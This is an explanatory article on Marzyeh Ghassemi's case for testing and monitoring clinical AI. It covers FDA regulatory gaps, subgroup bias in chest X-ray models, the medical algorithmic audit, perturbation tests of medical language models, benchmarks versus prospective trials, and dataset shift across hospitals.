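# Marzyeh Ghassemi on auditing, monitoring and regulating clinical AI

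## Why does Ghassemi say clinical AI escapes the checks that drugs and devices face?

Marzyeh Ghassemi is a computer scientist and associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ghassemi leads Healthy ML, a research group that builds machine-learning models for health care and works to stop them from learning biased rules that harm minority patients. Ghassemi also argues publicly for testing clinical AI on different groups of patients before hospitals use it, and for monitoring it afterwards. Clinical AI here means software built by machine learning that informs or makes decisions about patients' care.

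The argument runs through a string of papers, commentaries and interviews, most of them with co-authors. The main ones are:

- *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), with Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, on whether doctors need an explanation of each prediction.
- *Machine learning and health need better values* (2022), by Ghassemi and Shakir Mohamed of the AI company DeepMind.
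- *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), by Xiaoxuan Liu, Ben Glocker and colleagues, Ghassemi among them, which sets out a method for finding a system's errors.
- *Taking Off with AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Bondi-Kelly, Tom Hartvigsen and colleagues, with Ghassemi as last of twelve authors.
- A September 2024 commentary in *Nature Computational Science* with Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University, proposing labels for AI systems like those on prescription drugs, and an interview about it, MIT News' *3 Questions*.
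- An October 2024 commentary in *NEJM AI*, with Maia Hightower of the company Equality AI among the co-authors, on medical algorithms that use no AI at all.
- Two papers from 2026: *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, with Haoran Zhang, Nigam Shah and others, and *Avoiding Common Failures in AI for Health and Medicine*, with Olawale Salaudeen, Haoran Zhang and others.

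Ghassemi says most plainly in the 2024 interview that clinical AI escapes the usual checks. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of those checks.

### How the FDA handles a drug or a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises drugs and medical devices. Its review starts from the intended use, the developer's formal statement of what a product does, for which patients and in which setting. Under the FDA guidance that Liu and colleagues quote, device developers should specify the disease or condition and the patient population, and include any differences by gender, race or ethnicity in the labelling.

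The developer then has to show that the product is safe and effective for that use. For a new drug, this means clinical trials. For devices, the requirements rise with the risk, and many medium-risk devices take a lighter route called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. So the checks that software is said to escape can be much less demanding than a clinical trial.

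An authorised drug or device comes with a label describing its uses and risks. Once it is on sale, reports and data on it are collected, which is called postmarket surveillance. This is done because trials are small. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 people, but it will affect about a hundred people among a million users, and the pattern will become visible if enough doctors report what they see.

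### How software gets out

Software can count as a medical device, and the FDA had authorised nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices by October 2024, according to MIT News' *AI in health should be regulated, but don't forget about the algorithms*. But the agency regulates only some of the AI products used in health care, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products* explains.

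Congress created part of the gap deliberately in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act took some clinical decision support tools out of the legal definition of a device. Clinical decision support tools, which may or may not use AI, give clinicians patient-specific information or advice for a decision. The exemption covers tools whose recommendations are informational, not mandatory, according to *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Software that analyses medical images, such as X-rays, is still a device and does not qualify. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software, so in effect the law treats the doctor as the safety check.

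The FDA came to doubt that doctors always play this role. According to HealthExec's *Gottlieb*, its 2022 guidance made the exemption harder to get out of concern that physicians who are short of time or unsure of themselves will defer to the software. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, objected that software that only helps clinicians decide should not be labeled a medical device. According to the AEI account, the stricter guidance could discourage developers from building these tools into patients' electronic records, where they could draw on many streams of data at once.

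Other software stays in use without review although no exemption clearly covers it. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Corso, Kim and colleagues, observes that health systems know some of their decision support software falls under the FDA's authority, but ambiguous rules and light enforcement let existing practice continue. Clinical risk scores are simple formulas that estimate a patient's chance of some outcome from a handful of variables. The *NEJM AI* commentary points out that no regulator oversees the scores that decision support tools produce, though 65% of US physicians use such tools every month, as MIT News reported. Isaac Kohane, the journal's editor-in-chief, commented that the scores are only as good as the data and variables behind them, and should meet the same standards as AI if they affect decisions.

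Nobody in this debate offers a count of unreviewed software. I. Glenn Cohen, a health-law scholar at Harvard, said in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that the vast majority of medical AI never goes before a federal regulator. That is an expert's judgement, and hospital surveys indicate the scale only indirectly. A *Health Affairs* study found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, which McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, describes as AI-based tools. Healthcare Dive reported that only 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. A newer federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, puts use at 71% of hospitals in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The *Health Affairs* figure for use includes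 appointment-scheduling tools, which no one proposes to regulate like a drug. The testing figures matter more for Ghassemi's case, because they suggest that many hospitals do not check the tools that regulators leave unreviewed.

### Painkillers and MRI machines

In the MIT News interview, Ghassemi begins by acknowledging that doctors often rely on things they do not fully understand. Sometimes this is because the science is incomplete, and Ghassemi gives the example of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose mechanism remains unclear. In other cases, the knowledge is simply left to other specialists, since nobody expects a clinician to be able to service an MRI machine.

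Ghassemi's explanation for why doctors use the product despite both kinds of ignorance is that other people check it and deal with its problems. The FDA or another federal agency has certified the drug or device for use in a specific setting. If an MRI machine goes out of calibration, the manufacturer's technician fixes it under a service contract. If many people who take a drug seem to develop the same allergy, a reporting system allows someone to notice and act.

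Ghassemi says that models, whether or not they use AI, "skirt a lot of these approval and long-term monitoring processes". With less surveillance of what models predict or generate, hospitals would find it harder to catch bad outputs. The text-generating models hospitals already use could be biased.

Ghassemi is right to limit her claim to "a lot of" clinical AI, since about a thousand devices did go through the FDA. Her argument does not require doctors to understand the model. By her reasoning, a completely opaque system would be acceptable if someone had tested it properly for its stated use and someone was monitoring it.

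That idea is central to Ghassemi's 2021 paper with Oakden-Rayner and Beam. The philosopher Alex John London had already defended a similar position in 2019, and Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023) reconstructs the position to dispute it. The most accurate models are black boxes, too complex for any human to follow why a given input led to a given output. One popular remedy is to generate an explanation afterwards, often a heat map that colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. A heat map shows which areas mattered but not what in them mattered, so the clinician has to fill in the rest and will probably assume that the model responded to whatever the clinician would have looked for. Critics add that such explanations may have no causal connection with how the model reached its output.

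Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explanations are useful to people developing a system, but they want decisions to act on a single prediction to rest on validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not bear a disproportionate share of the harm. Doctors already judge some drugs this way, prescribing them because randomised trials show that they work, even though their mechanism is still unknown after decades of research. I think the strongest reason to prefer validation is confirmation bias, because a clinician inclined to agree with the model can find a heat map reassuring even when the answer is wrong, and that inclination does not affect a count of wrong answers.

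Holm replies that validated accuracy is not enough for decisions that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. Suppose an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. The clinician can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this operation is likely to do better than the alternatives, which she needs to know to choose. Holm grants that validated accuracy can be enough for some other decisions. The objection is good for treatment choices that depend on a patient's values, and weaker for, say, deciding whose scan a radiologist should read first. Because Holm calls for explanation in addition to validation, the objection gives a regulator no reason to demand less testing.

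The dispute matters more for the 2016 exemption, which depends on the clinician being able to review the basis for a recommendation. If after-the-fact explanations mislead in the way the 2021 paper describes, clinicians can appear to have reviewed that basis when they haven't. They would then be a poor safety check on the models that are hardest to understand.

### Aviation

In a 2022 paper, Ghassemi and Mohamed write that people in aviation and space exploration rigorously study whether a technical support tool is practical and how it affects the work around it. Machine-learning researchers often leave those questions to whoever installs the tool later, even though a tool helps patients only if it changes what staff do. Ghassemi and Mohamed also warn that if regulators judge a product by its average performance, companies may neglect how well it works for minorities. They suggest that the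 FDA could require developers to disclose results by subgroup.

Bondi-Kelly and colleagues turned the comparison into proposals the following year. Ouyang writes in *Stratospheric safety standards* that the project grew out of conversations between Ghassemi and Julie Shah, an MIT professor of aeronautics. Becoming an airline captain takes about 15 years and requires 1,500 hours of logged flight time, and the team sees this as a possible model for training doctors to use AI tools. Pilots who report their own unintentional unsafe acts can keep their licences under "limited immunity", and the team wants similar encouragement for people who report unsafe AI tools in health care. It also proposes an independent body, like the National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate malfunctioning AI systems. The Board investigates crashes but leaves enforcement to the Federal Aviation Administration.

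Aviation is better evidence for building institutions gradually than for what a single statute can do. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, but the worst year on record for fatal accidents was 1929, with 51. At that rate, today's volume of flying would lead to about 7,000 fatal accidents a year. According to the paper, Congress built the present system over decades.

Crashes are also easier to investigate than medical errors because everyone knows when one has happened. Ouyang cites a World Health Organization figure that about one in ten patients in rich countries suffers an adverse event during hospital care. Among so many adverse events, a model that misses a few more diagnoses in one group of patients may not cause any incident that would prompt an investigation. An aviation-style board would therefore need someone to be measuring errors already.

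### A pill is the same in every hospital

The comparison between drugs and clinical AI is complicated by how each handles variation. In a paper Ghassemi co-wrote, Liu and colleagues point out that a drug has the same chemical structure for every patient, and the variation lies in how patients respond. An AI system is acutely sensitive to variation in its input because it uses differences between patients to make individual predictions. It has no clinical knowledge to separate the differences that matter from those that do not. In their example, a system might learn to diagnose skin cancer from the ink marks surgeons draw on the skin instead of from the lesion.

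Cohen says in the Harvard Gazette interview that aspirin and statins work differently in different people, but researchers can largely describe those differences in advance. Cohen contrasts this with medical AI, whose performance depends on how a hospital implements it, including the hospital's staffing, its resources and the experience of the people using the AI. Ghassemi tells MIT News that models trained in one location tend to do worse in another. Developers can also change a model after its release, whereas a drug like acetaminophen stays the same.

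All this makes the comparison a weaker guide to how much one approval proves. A good trial in Boston is better evidence of how a drug will work in rural Texas than of how a model will. The comparison still serves Ghassemi's purpose, which is to ask who vouches for a product that its users cannot inspect. If anything, a product whose behaviour changes with its surroundings needs more checking after approval than a pill does. The MRI machine is a closer match than the pill, since it too can drift and need recalibration on site.

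Generative AI raises a harder problem, because FDA review depends on a specific intended use. Large language models have tens of thousands of possible uses in health care, and testing each one before release would take an impossible number of studies, according to Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024). Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health conclude that the device framework is the wrong one. In *JAMA Health Forum*, they propose overseeing generative AI roughly as society oversees clinicians, as Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. A system would pass certification exams, work under expert supervision like a medical resident, and undergo retraining and recertification over time. Either the FDA or a new public-private board with the power to certify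 and decertify could run this. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a similar licensing scheme, with a defined scope of practice for each system.

Patel's employer sells generative AI, so it has a stake in which framework is adopted, but the objection to use-by-use testing is sound in itself. On paper, Patel and Blumenthal's alternative is not lax. It keeps a test before practice, supervision afterwards and a way to withdraw permission, all of which Ghassemi says models lack. But it does not tie permission to a particular task. Ghassemi would keep that tie even for flexible models by having developers state approved and unapproved uses. For example, a hospital should not take a model tested for turning clinical notes into billing codes and use it to decide who gets referred to a specialist. A doctor's licence covers many tasks that no examiner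 ever set, because long experience with doctors suggests that competence carries over from one task to another. Patel and Blumenthal's scheme works only if the same is true of a language model, and showing that would require testing the model on the tasks themselves.

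## What should be tested before a clinical AI system is used on patients?

Even a test on the right task can mislead a hospital if it reports only an average. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) show this in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, using Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product that reads chest X-rays. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it correctly flags, averaged 84% across 27 studies, and women made up 47% of the patients. If the product caught every ill man, it could miss a third of the ill women and still score 84%. The typical share of Asian patients in the review was 14%, and the product could miss every ill patient in a group that small and still score 84%.

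Those are mathematically possible worst cases, and nobody has reported the product doing this. But few published studies give buyers enough information to rule out such gaps. Walston and colleagues examined 545 studies validating 252 commercial radiology products and found that only 77 gave both results by sex, age or race and the size of each group. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to do so.

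### The dispute over chest X-rays

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, with Ghassemi as last author) reports gaps between groups in models that looked good on average. The researchers trained the same type of neural network on each of three public X-ray collections, from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and then on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images.

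Averaged over the conditions, the models' AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, at or near the best results then published. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

The AUC only describes how well a model ranks patients. Acting on a score requires a threshold, and the team picked a single one for all patients. They measured underdiagnosis by how often each model labelled ill patients "no finding". This error worried them most in triage, where patients wrongly labelled healthy drop down the queue.

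In the Boston data, the only collection for which the team had race and insurance information, the models underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than others. Patients in two of these groups were often underdiagnosed at even higher rates. The models also flagged healthy people in these groups as ill less often, so they leaned towards calling these patients healthy rather than just making more errors of both kinds. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 fared worst instead, but some of those groups were tiny, and the NIH hospital admits only people whose illness it is studying.

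Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that this design could not establish underdiagnosis by the models. They objected largely to the labels used to score the models, not to testing itself, and Glocker published the medical algorithmic audit with Ghassemi the same year. The team they criticized had split each collection at random into training and test images, so any bias in the labels was in both. If doctors had overlooked disease more often in Black patients, a model that learned to overlook it too would match the faulty labels and pass, while a model that detected the disease would score worse. The labels were also noisy, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports.

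The critics also pointed out that the share of X-rays that were healthy differed between groups. In the Stanford data, 9% of Black women over 40 had "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. Applying one threshold to such different groups will produce different error rates even if the model reads everyone's X-rays equally well. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a related criticism in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

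Later work partly supports both sides. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models in the two hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between race groups. At the shared threshold, though, the false-alarm rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. So error rates differ between groups, but apparently not because the models are worse at ranking some groups' X-rays.

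Moving the threshold is a possible remedy that doesn't require retraining the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues objected to setting a separate threshold for each group, because it requires knowing which group a patient belongs to, the boundaries of race are unclear, and small groups give too little data to set a threshold well. Using one lower threshold for everyone can also create extra work. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for rare chest findings. Lowering its thresholds cut missed cases from 47 to 27 per 100, but increased rare-finding flags from 5 to 39 per 100 X-rays. A useful test therefore reports errors at the threshold the hospital will use, along with the extra work that threshold creates.

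Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly addressed the complaint about labels in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, where they tested a newer model on 666 Stanford X-rays that radiologists had labelled directly. The model matched or beat three radiologists on average, but its gaps between groups in missed disease were larger than theirs. With only 666 images, the number of, say, Black women with any one condition must be small. There is good evidence that error rates differ between groups once a hospital acts on a score. The evidence is much weaker for the 2021 paper's further claim that models amplify doctors' own underdiagnosis, since testing that requires knowing which patients the doctors missed.

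### How an audit finds the groups that matter

Race and sex are obvious things to check, and the medical algorithmic audit is meant to find what else to check. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a procedure that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues designed for AI in general, and illustrate it with Oakden-Rayner's audit of a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

Auditors begin with scoping, which means defining the system's intended use and intended impact. The hip system was intended to detect fractures near the top of the thigh bone, so that staff could admit the patient under the orthopaedic team and book further imaging if necessary. Its intended impact included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The developer writes the statement of use, but the hospital is better placed to say what impact it wants. Auditors also identify any outcome so bad that it should never happen,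 as surgeons do with operating on the wrong limb.

In the mapping step, auditors list the people and data they need, trace how the system fits into care, and ask what could go wrong before, inside and after it. The technique comes from engineering, where it is called failure modes and effects analysis. Each risk gets a risk priority number, which combines scores for severity (how bad the consequences would be), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detection (how well existing safeguards would catch it in time). The hip audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4, with occurrence ranging from at most once in six months to several times a day. The auditor left out detection because staff could not easily catch most of the failures, so nearly all would have scored the same.

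Auditors can use the number to decide what to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark. The scores are subjective, and combining them discards information. If an auditor multiplies them, as engineers usually do, a rare error that could kill (4 × 1) ties with a harmless one that happens several times a day (1 × 4). The list also contains only the failures that somebody thought of.

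Artifact collection means gathering the documents, data and model outputs that the tests will need. The training data is a low priority, because a deep-learning model can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still do badly on other data. A datasheet describing the patients in the training data is more useful, since it can show which kinds of patients are scarce. Auditors seldom get the model's code and parameters, because developers guard them as intellectual property. Black-box access, which lets auditors submit new cases and receive the outputs, is usually enough. To count errors, auditors need only the inputs, the outputs and the right answers, though the right answers are often the hardest of these to get.

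### Fractures in abnormal bones

The testing step starts with exploratory error analysis, in which auditors go through the system's mistakes one by one and look for what they have in common. In the hip audit, many of the mistakes involved abnormal bones or joints, such as in Paget's disease. Nobody had labelled these cases, so the auditor labelled them all. The system was wrong on 50% of them, compared with 2.5% of cases overall.

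Liu and colleagues give the two rates. To see how one hides the other, assume that 10 in every 1,000 X-rays show abnormal bones:

| X-rays | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bones or joints | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All others | 990 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |

Fixing the problem completely would lower the overall error rate only from 2.5% to 2.0%. A buyer comparing overall error rates would hardly notice a failure that makes the system useless for these patients.

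The 50% error rate is uncertain, though, because it comes from so few cases. Five errors in 10 cases gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the result, of roughly 19% to 81%. Fifty errors in 100 cases would narrow it to about 40% to 60%. Checking many groups also makes chance findings more likely. If auditors check 20 groups that do not really differ, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect one false alarm on average. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads to confirm in a larger sample. The 50% result is well worth following up, since even the bottom of its interval is more than seven times the average.

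Testing whether a system works equally well for different groups takes more patients than most studies have. For a tuberculosis detector with a sensitivity near 90%, Walston and colleagues estimate that a fair comparison of men and women needs at least 139 infected patients of each sex. If one patient in ten has the disease, the study would need about 2,800 people. Using this method, they suspect that 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets are too small.

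Subgroup testing covers both groups that auditors define in advance and groups they find among the errors. Some groups, such as those based on age, sex and ethnicity, are recorded in patients' records. Others depend on the task, and a clinician has to identify them. One model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for images showing a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Chest drains are the treatment for collapsed lungs. The model had partly learned to detect the drain, so it did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those whose doctors had already made one. Testing by race and sex alone might never have exposed this.

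In adversarial testing, auditors deliberately change the input and see how the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, showed that the left and right markers on an X-ray, or the position of the shoulders, could mislead a COVID-19 detector. Of all the tests, this one is most likely to need the model itself, although auditors can often use real or simulated cases chosen to be difficult instead.

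The last step is reflection, when the auditors weigh the results against the intended use and decide what to do. Developers can retrain the model or change its decision threshold. Hospitals can add human checks, restrict the system to some patients or refuse to use it. They can also agree in advance on a hard stop threshold, a minimum performance below which they will withdraw the system. For the hip system, the suggested fix was to exclude patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirmed the problem. Exclusion protects those patients from the tool's errors, but Liu and colleagues worry that it could create a two-tier service in which some groups never get the benefits. Deciding fairly would require knowing how often radiologists misread the same bones, but hospitals do not routinely measure human error rates for most tasks.

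### Typos and exclamation marks

Language models are well suited to black-box adversarial testing because an auditor can rewrite a message and send it again. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), with Ghassemi as last author, did this in *The Medium is the Message*, using patients' questions about cancer care and health questions from Reddit. In nine versions, they swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the wording uncertain or colourful, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put everything in lower or upper case, without changing anything of clinical importance. The changes were meant to resemble messages from people such as anxious patients or those with limited English. The team recorded whether each of four models, including GPT-4, told the patient to manage at home, come in for a visit or have something like a lab test.

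Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the team used repeats of the original question as a baseline. On average, the alterations changed the advice about managing at home 7 percentage points more often than repetition did. They also made the models switch to recommending home care about 5 points more often, and make that switch wrongly, judged by clinicians' answers, about 4 points more often. Colourful language had the largest effect, changing the advice 13 points more often. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly advised against a visit. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a hospital that checked only the average would have missed these problems.

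Ghassemi called the work "strong evidence that models must be audited before use in health care" in MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. The article overstates the result when it describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, because the paper's 7-percentage-point figure counts changes of advice in both directions.

The study has weaknesses. One small language model, Llama-3-8B, wrote some of the altered messages and sorted the answers, although it was also one of the four models under test. Clinicians' answers were available for only some of the cases. The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared models with human readers and found that changes of gender and style affected the models more. The readers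 were 36 medical students, who are a weak substitute for practising clinicians. When asked directly for a yes or no, the models almost never recommended managing at home, and the students did so about 37 percentage points more often. Used that way, the models are more likely to err by sending people to a clinic who could have stayed at home. The type of error seems to depend on how a hospital sets up the model, so auditors should test it with the same prompts and message formats that will be used with patients.

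### When is a model ready for patients?

An audit looks for errors but does not show that patients do better. For that, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), again with Ghassemi as last author, want prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the moment a tool is used. In their position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, they accept benchmarks as a way to pick promising candidates but not as grounds for putting one into use. Benchmarks are the standard sets of questions or old cases on which developers compare models. They write that some systems with high scores have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients.

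One version of the abstract of *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) states that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness", while another states only that they often show very little about it. The weaker claim leaves room for better benchmarks, and the paper aims for them by recommending that developers report results by type of medical skill and choose benchmarks that match the planned use.

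A reanalysis of a trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that better benchmarks could reveal some, but not all, of the accuracy lost when the public uses a model. In the trial, language models identified patients' conditions 95% of the time when given complete descriptions written by doctors. Members of the public who used the models to work out what was wrong were right 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the drop. Accuracy fell to 83% with questions in patients' own words and to 64% when the exchange took several turns, losses that a more realistic benchmark could reveal. The remaining 30 points depended on what people did with the answers, which test questions can't measure. The split comes from one trial and may not hold elsewhere, but it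 favours the stronger version of Zhang and colleagues' claim wherever a human makes the final decision.

Two results from 2026 show the difference in practice, though the comparison is the writer's, not Zhang and colleagues'. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study of its system MAI-DxO in *Science*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. The system had to ask questions and order tests, which is closer to a doctor's work than answering exam questions. But the cases were simulations, so they cannot show how the system copes with a patient who forgets a symptom, or whether doctors would follow its advice when it is right and resist it when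 it is wrong. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, the results justify a trial of MAI-DxO on patients, but not yet its use in the clinic.

The Swedish mammography trial that Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 is much closer to what they ask for. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with no increase in false alarms. Because radiologists used the tool in a working screening programme, the result includes the effect of their trusting or ignoring it. The benefit to patients is still somewhat uncertain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which screening is supposed to prevent, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

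Subgroup testing is still necessary when a study is large. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a 2026 study with subgroup results for 45,602 women, found no notable differences between AI and human readers in any group, but 25 of its 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 women with cancer, too few to measure sensitivity precisely.

One objection to requiring trials is that they are slow, while developers replace their models every few months. A cancer screening trial, for example, has to wait for cancers to appear between screening rounds. By the time the results are out, the hospital may have to choose between an old version with evidence and a new one without. Delay also harms patients if the new tool is better. If MAI-DxO kept even half of its lead over physicians in real clinics, waiting years for proof would mean many missed diagnoses.

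This is a good argument against requiring a new multi-year trial for every version, but a weaker one against requiring any prospective study before first use, since such a study can be much shorter than a cancer trial. Raman and colleagues propose evaluating in stages, with cheap tests first and studies of people's behaviour and outcomes later. Developers could repeat the cheap tests for each new version. Gourabathina's team put the computing time for all the experiments in *The Medium is the Message* at under eight days on three graphics processors. Hospitals could then reserve trials for new uses and for major changes in how staff work with the tool. However, a trial's result may not carry over to the next version, even one that is just as accurate. If the new version writes more persuasively, doctors may follow its mistakes more often.

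## What should be watched after deployment, and by whom?

A model can also get worse when nobody changes it, because its surroundings change. Researchers use the term dataset shift for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Liu and colleagues list five kinds. The patients may be different (population shift), or the disease may be more or less common (prevalence shift) or have different signs (manifestation shift). A hospital may use different scanners or scanner settings (acquisition shift), and its doctors may apply diagnostic labels differently (annotation shift).

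These differences can be big. In the X-ray collections that Ghassemi's group often uses, about 40% of the Boston images are labelled "no finding", compared with 10% of the Stanford ones. When Liu and colleagues plotted brain scans from four sites, the largest differences were between the sites. If one site had supplied most of the ill patients, a model could have learned to recognise the site instead of the illness.

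Shift also happens within a single hospital over time. In the 2024 MIT News interview, Ghassemi says users should know whether a model's training data cover the Covid-19 pandemic, because medical practice was so different then. Data from before the pandemic include no Covid-19 patients, and data from 2020 may include an unusual mix of patients, since many people with milder problems stayed away from hospitals.

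### Fair in Boston

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, tested whether models made fair at one hospital stay fair at others. Ghassemi is the last author. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The figures here are from the preprint.

The team trained 3,456 models on X-rays from the Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and race and sex together). They used six training methods, five of them intended to reduce bias or make models more robust, for example by giving small groups more weight. They measured fairness by the gap between two groups in how often a model missed disease.

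Within the Boston data, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 in the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart, and some of the corrective methods closed it with little loss of AUC. On the "no finding" task, however, models with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration, meaning how well predicted risks match the real frequency of an outcome.

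The team then tried the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak. In other combinations fairness carried over well, almost perfectly for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs.

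One model was moved the other way, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, it wrongly labelled ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Ghassemi says in MIT's article on the study that hospitals are likely to use models this way, since most models are trained and validated on data from one source.

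The complaint about noisy labels also applies to this study, since a gap that appears at a new hospital could partly reflect how its radiologists write their reports. That makes it harder to say what went wrong with the models. Even so, a hospital that has only the developer's fairness figures cannot tell whether the model will miss more disease in its own female patients.

Yang and colleagues conclude that monitoring a model in each setting may be more useful than "out of the box guarantees". They want hospitals to continuously monitor overall performance, performance by group and patients' outcomes. Developers can also help before deployment through their choice of model. Choosing the model whose internal representation held the least information about patients' demographic groups led, on average, to smaller gaps between groups at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap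 at the original site.

### When the average hides a reversal

Yang and colleagues found that overall performance carries over fairly well. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, again with Ghassemi as last author, examined what that average might conceal in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any finding, using four collections, and treated the Boston hospital as the new site. Across all 71,433 Boston images, accuracy at the training sites and accuracy in Boston had a correlation of 0.86.

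The team then searched for a set of images on which the relationship reversed. Their algorithm, OODSelect, starts with a record of which images each model got right. It adjusts its selection of images until the models' accuracy on them is as negatively correlated as possible with their accuracy on data like their training data. The team ran the search with some of the models and checked the result on others. They found a set of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60.

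Both correlations can hold at once if the models that are more accurate where they were trained do slightly worse on most of these images and much better on the rest. Suppose one model is 1 percentage point less accurate than another on the 55,000 images and 10 points more accurate on the other 16,433. It makes 550 more errors on the first set and about 1,640 fewer on the second, so it is more accurate overall.

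Ghassemi told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The paper's evidence is weaker than that, because a correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency among many models and doesn't show that the top model came last, or how many more patients it would misdiagnose. The search was also designed to find a reversal. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the correlation stayed positive in random selections of images and was close to zero in the images that models most often got wrong. But the 55,000 images don't correspond to any one kind of patient that hospital staff would recognise, although some conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, were somewhat more common among them.

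This search requires the outputs of hundreds of models on labelled images, so a hospital that has bought one product cannot run it. When choosing a product, though, a hospital can test the candidates on its own patients, group by group, instead of relying on their average accuracy elsewhere.

A model can also work differently at different sites without being defective. Nigam Shah of Stanford, a co-author of Ghassemi's benchmarks paper, argues in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* that models based on biology alone should work the same for everyone, but that there is no reason to expect a model predicting hospital readmissions to work identically in Palo Alto and Mumbai. Shah would rather hospitals shared "recipes" for training and evaluating models locally. Models trained this way would suit local conditions better, but each hospital might then be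 the only one watching its model.

### What to record, and when to stop

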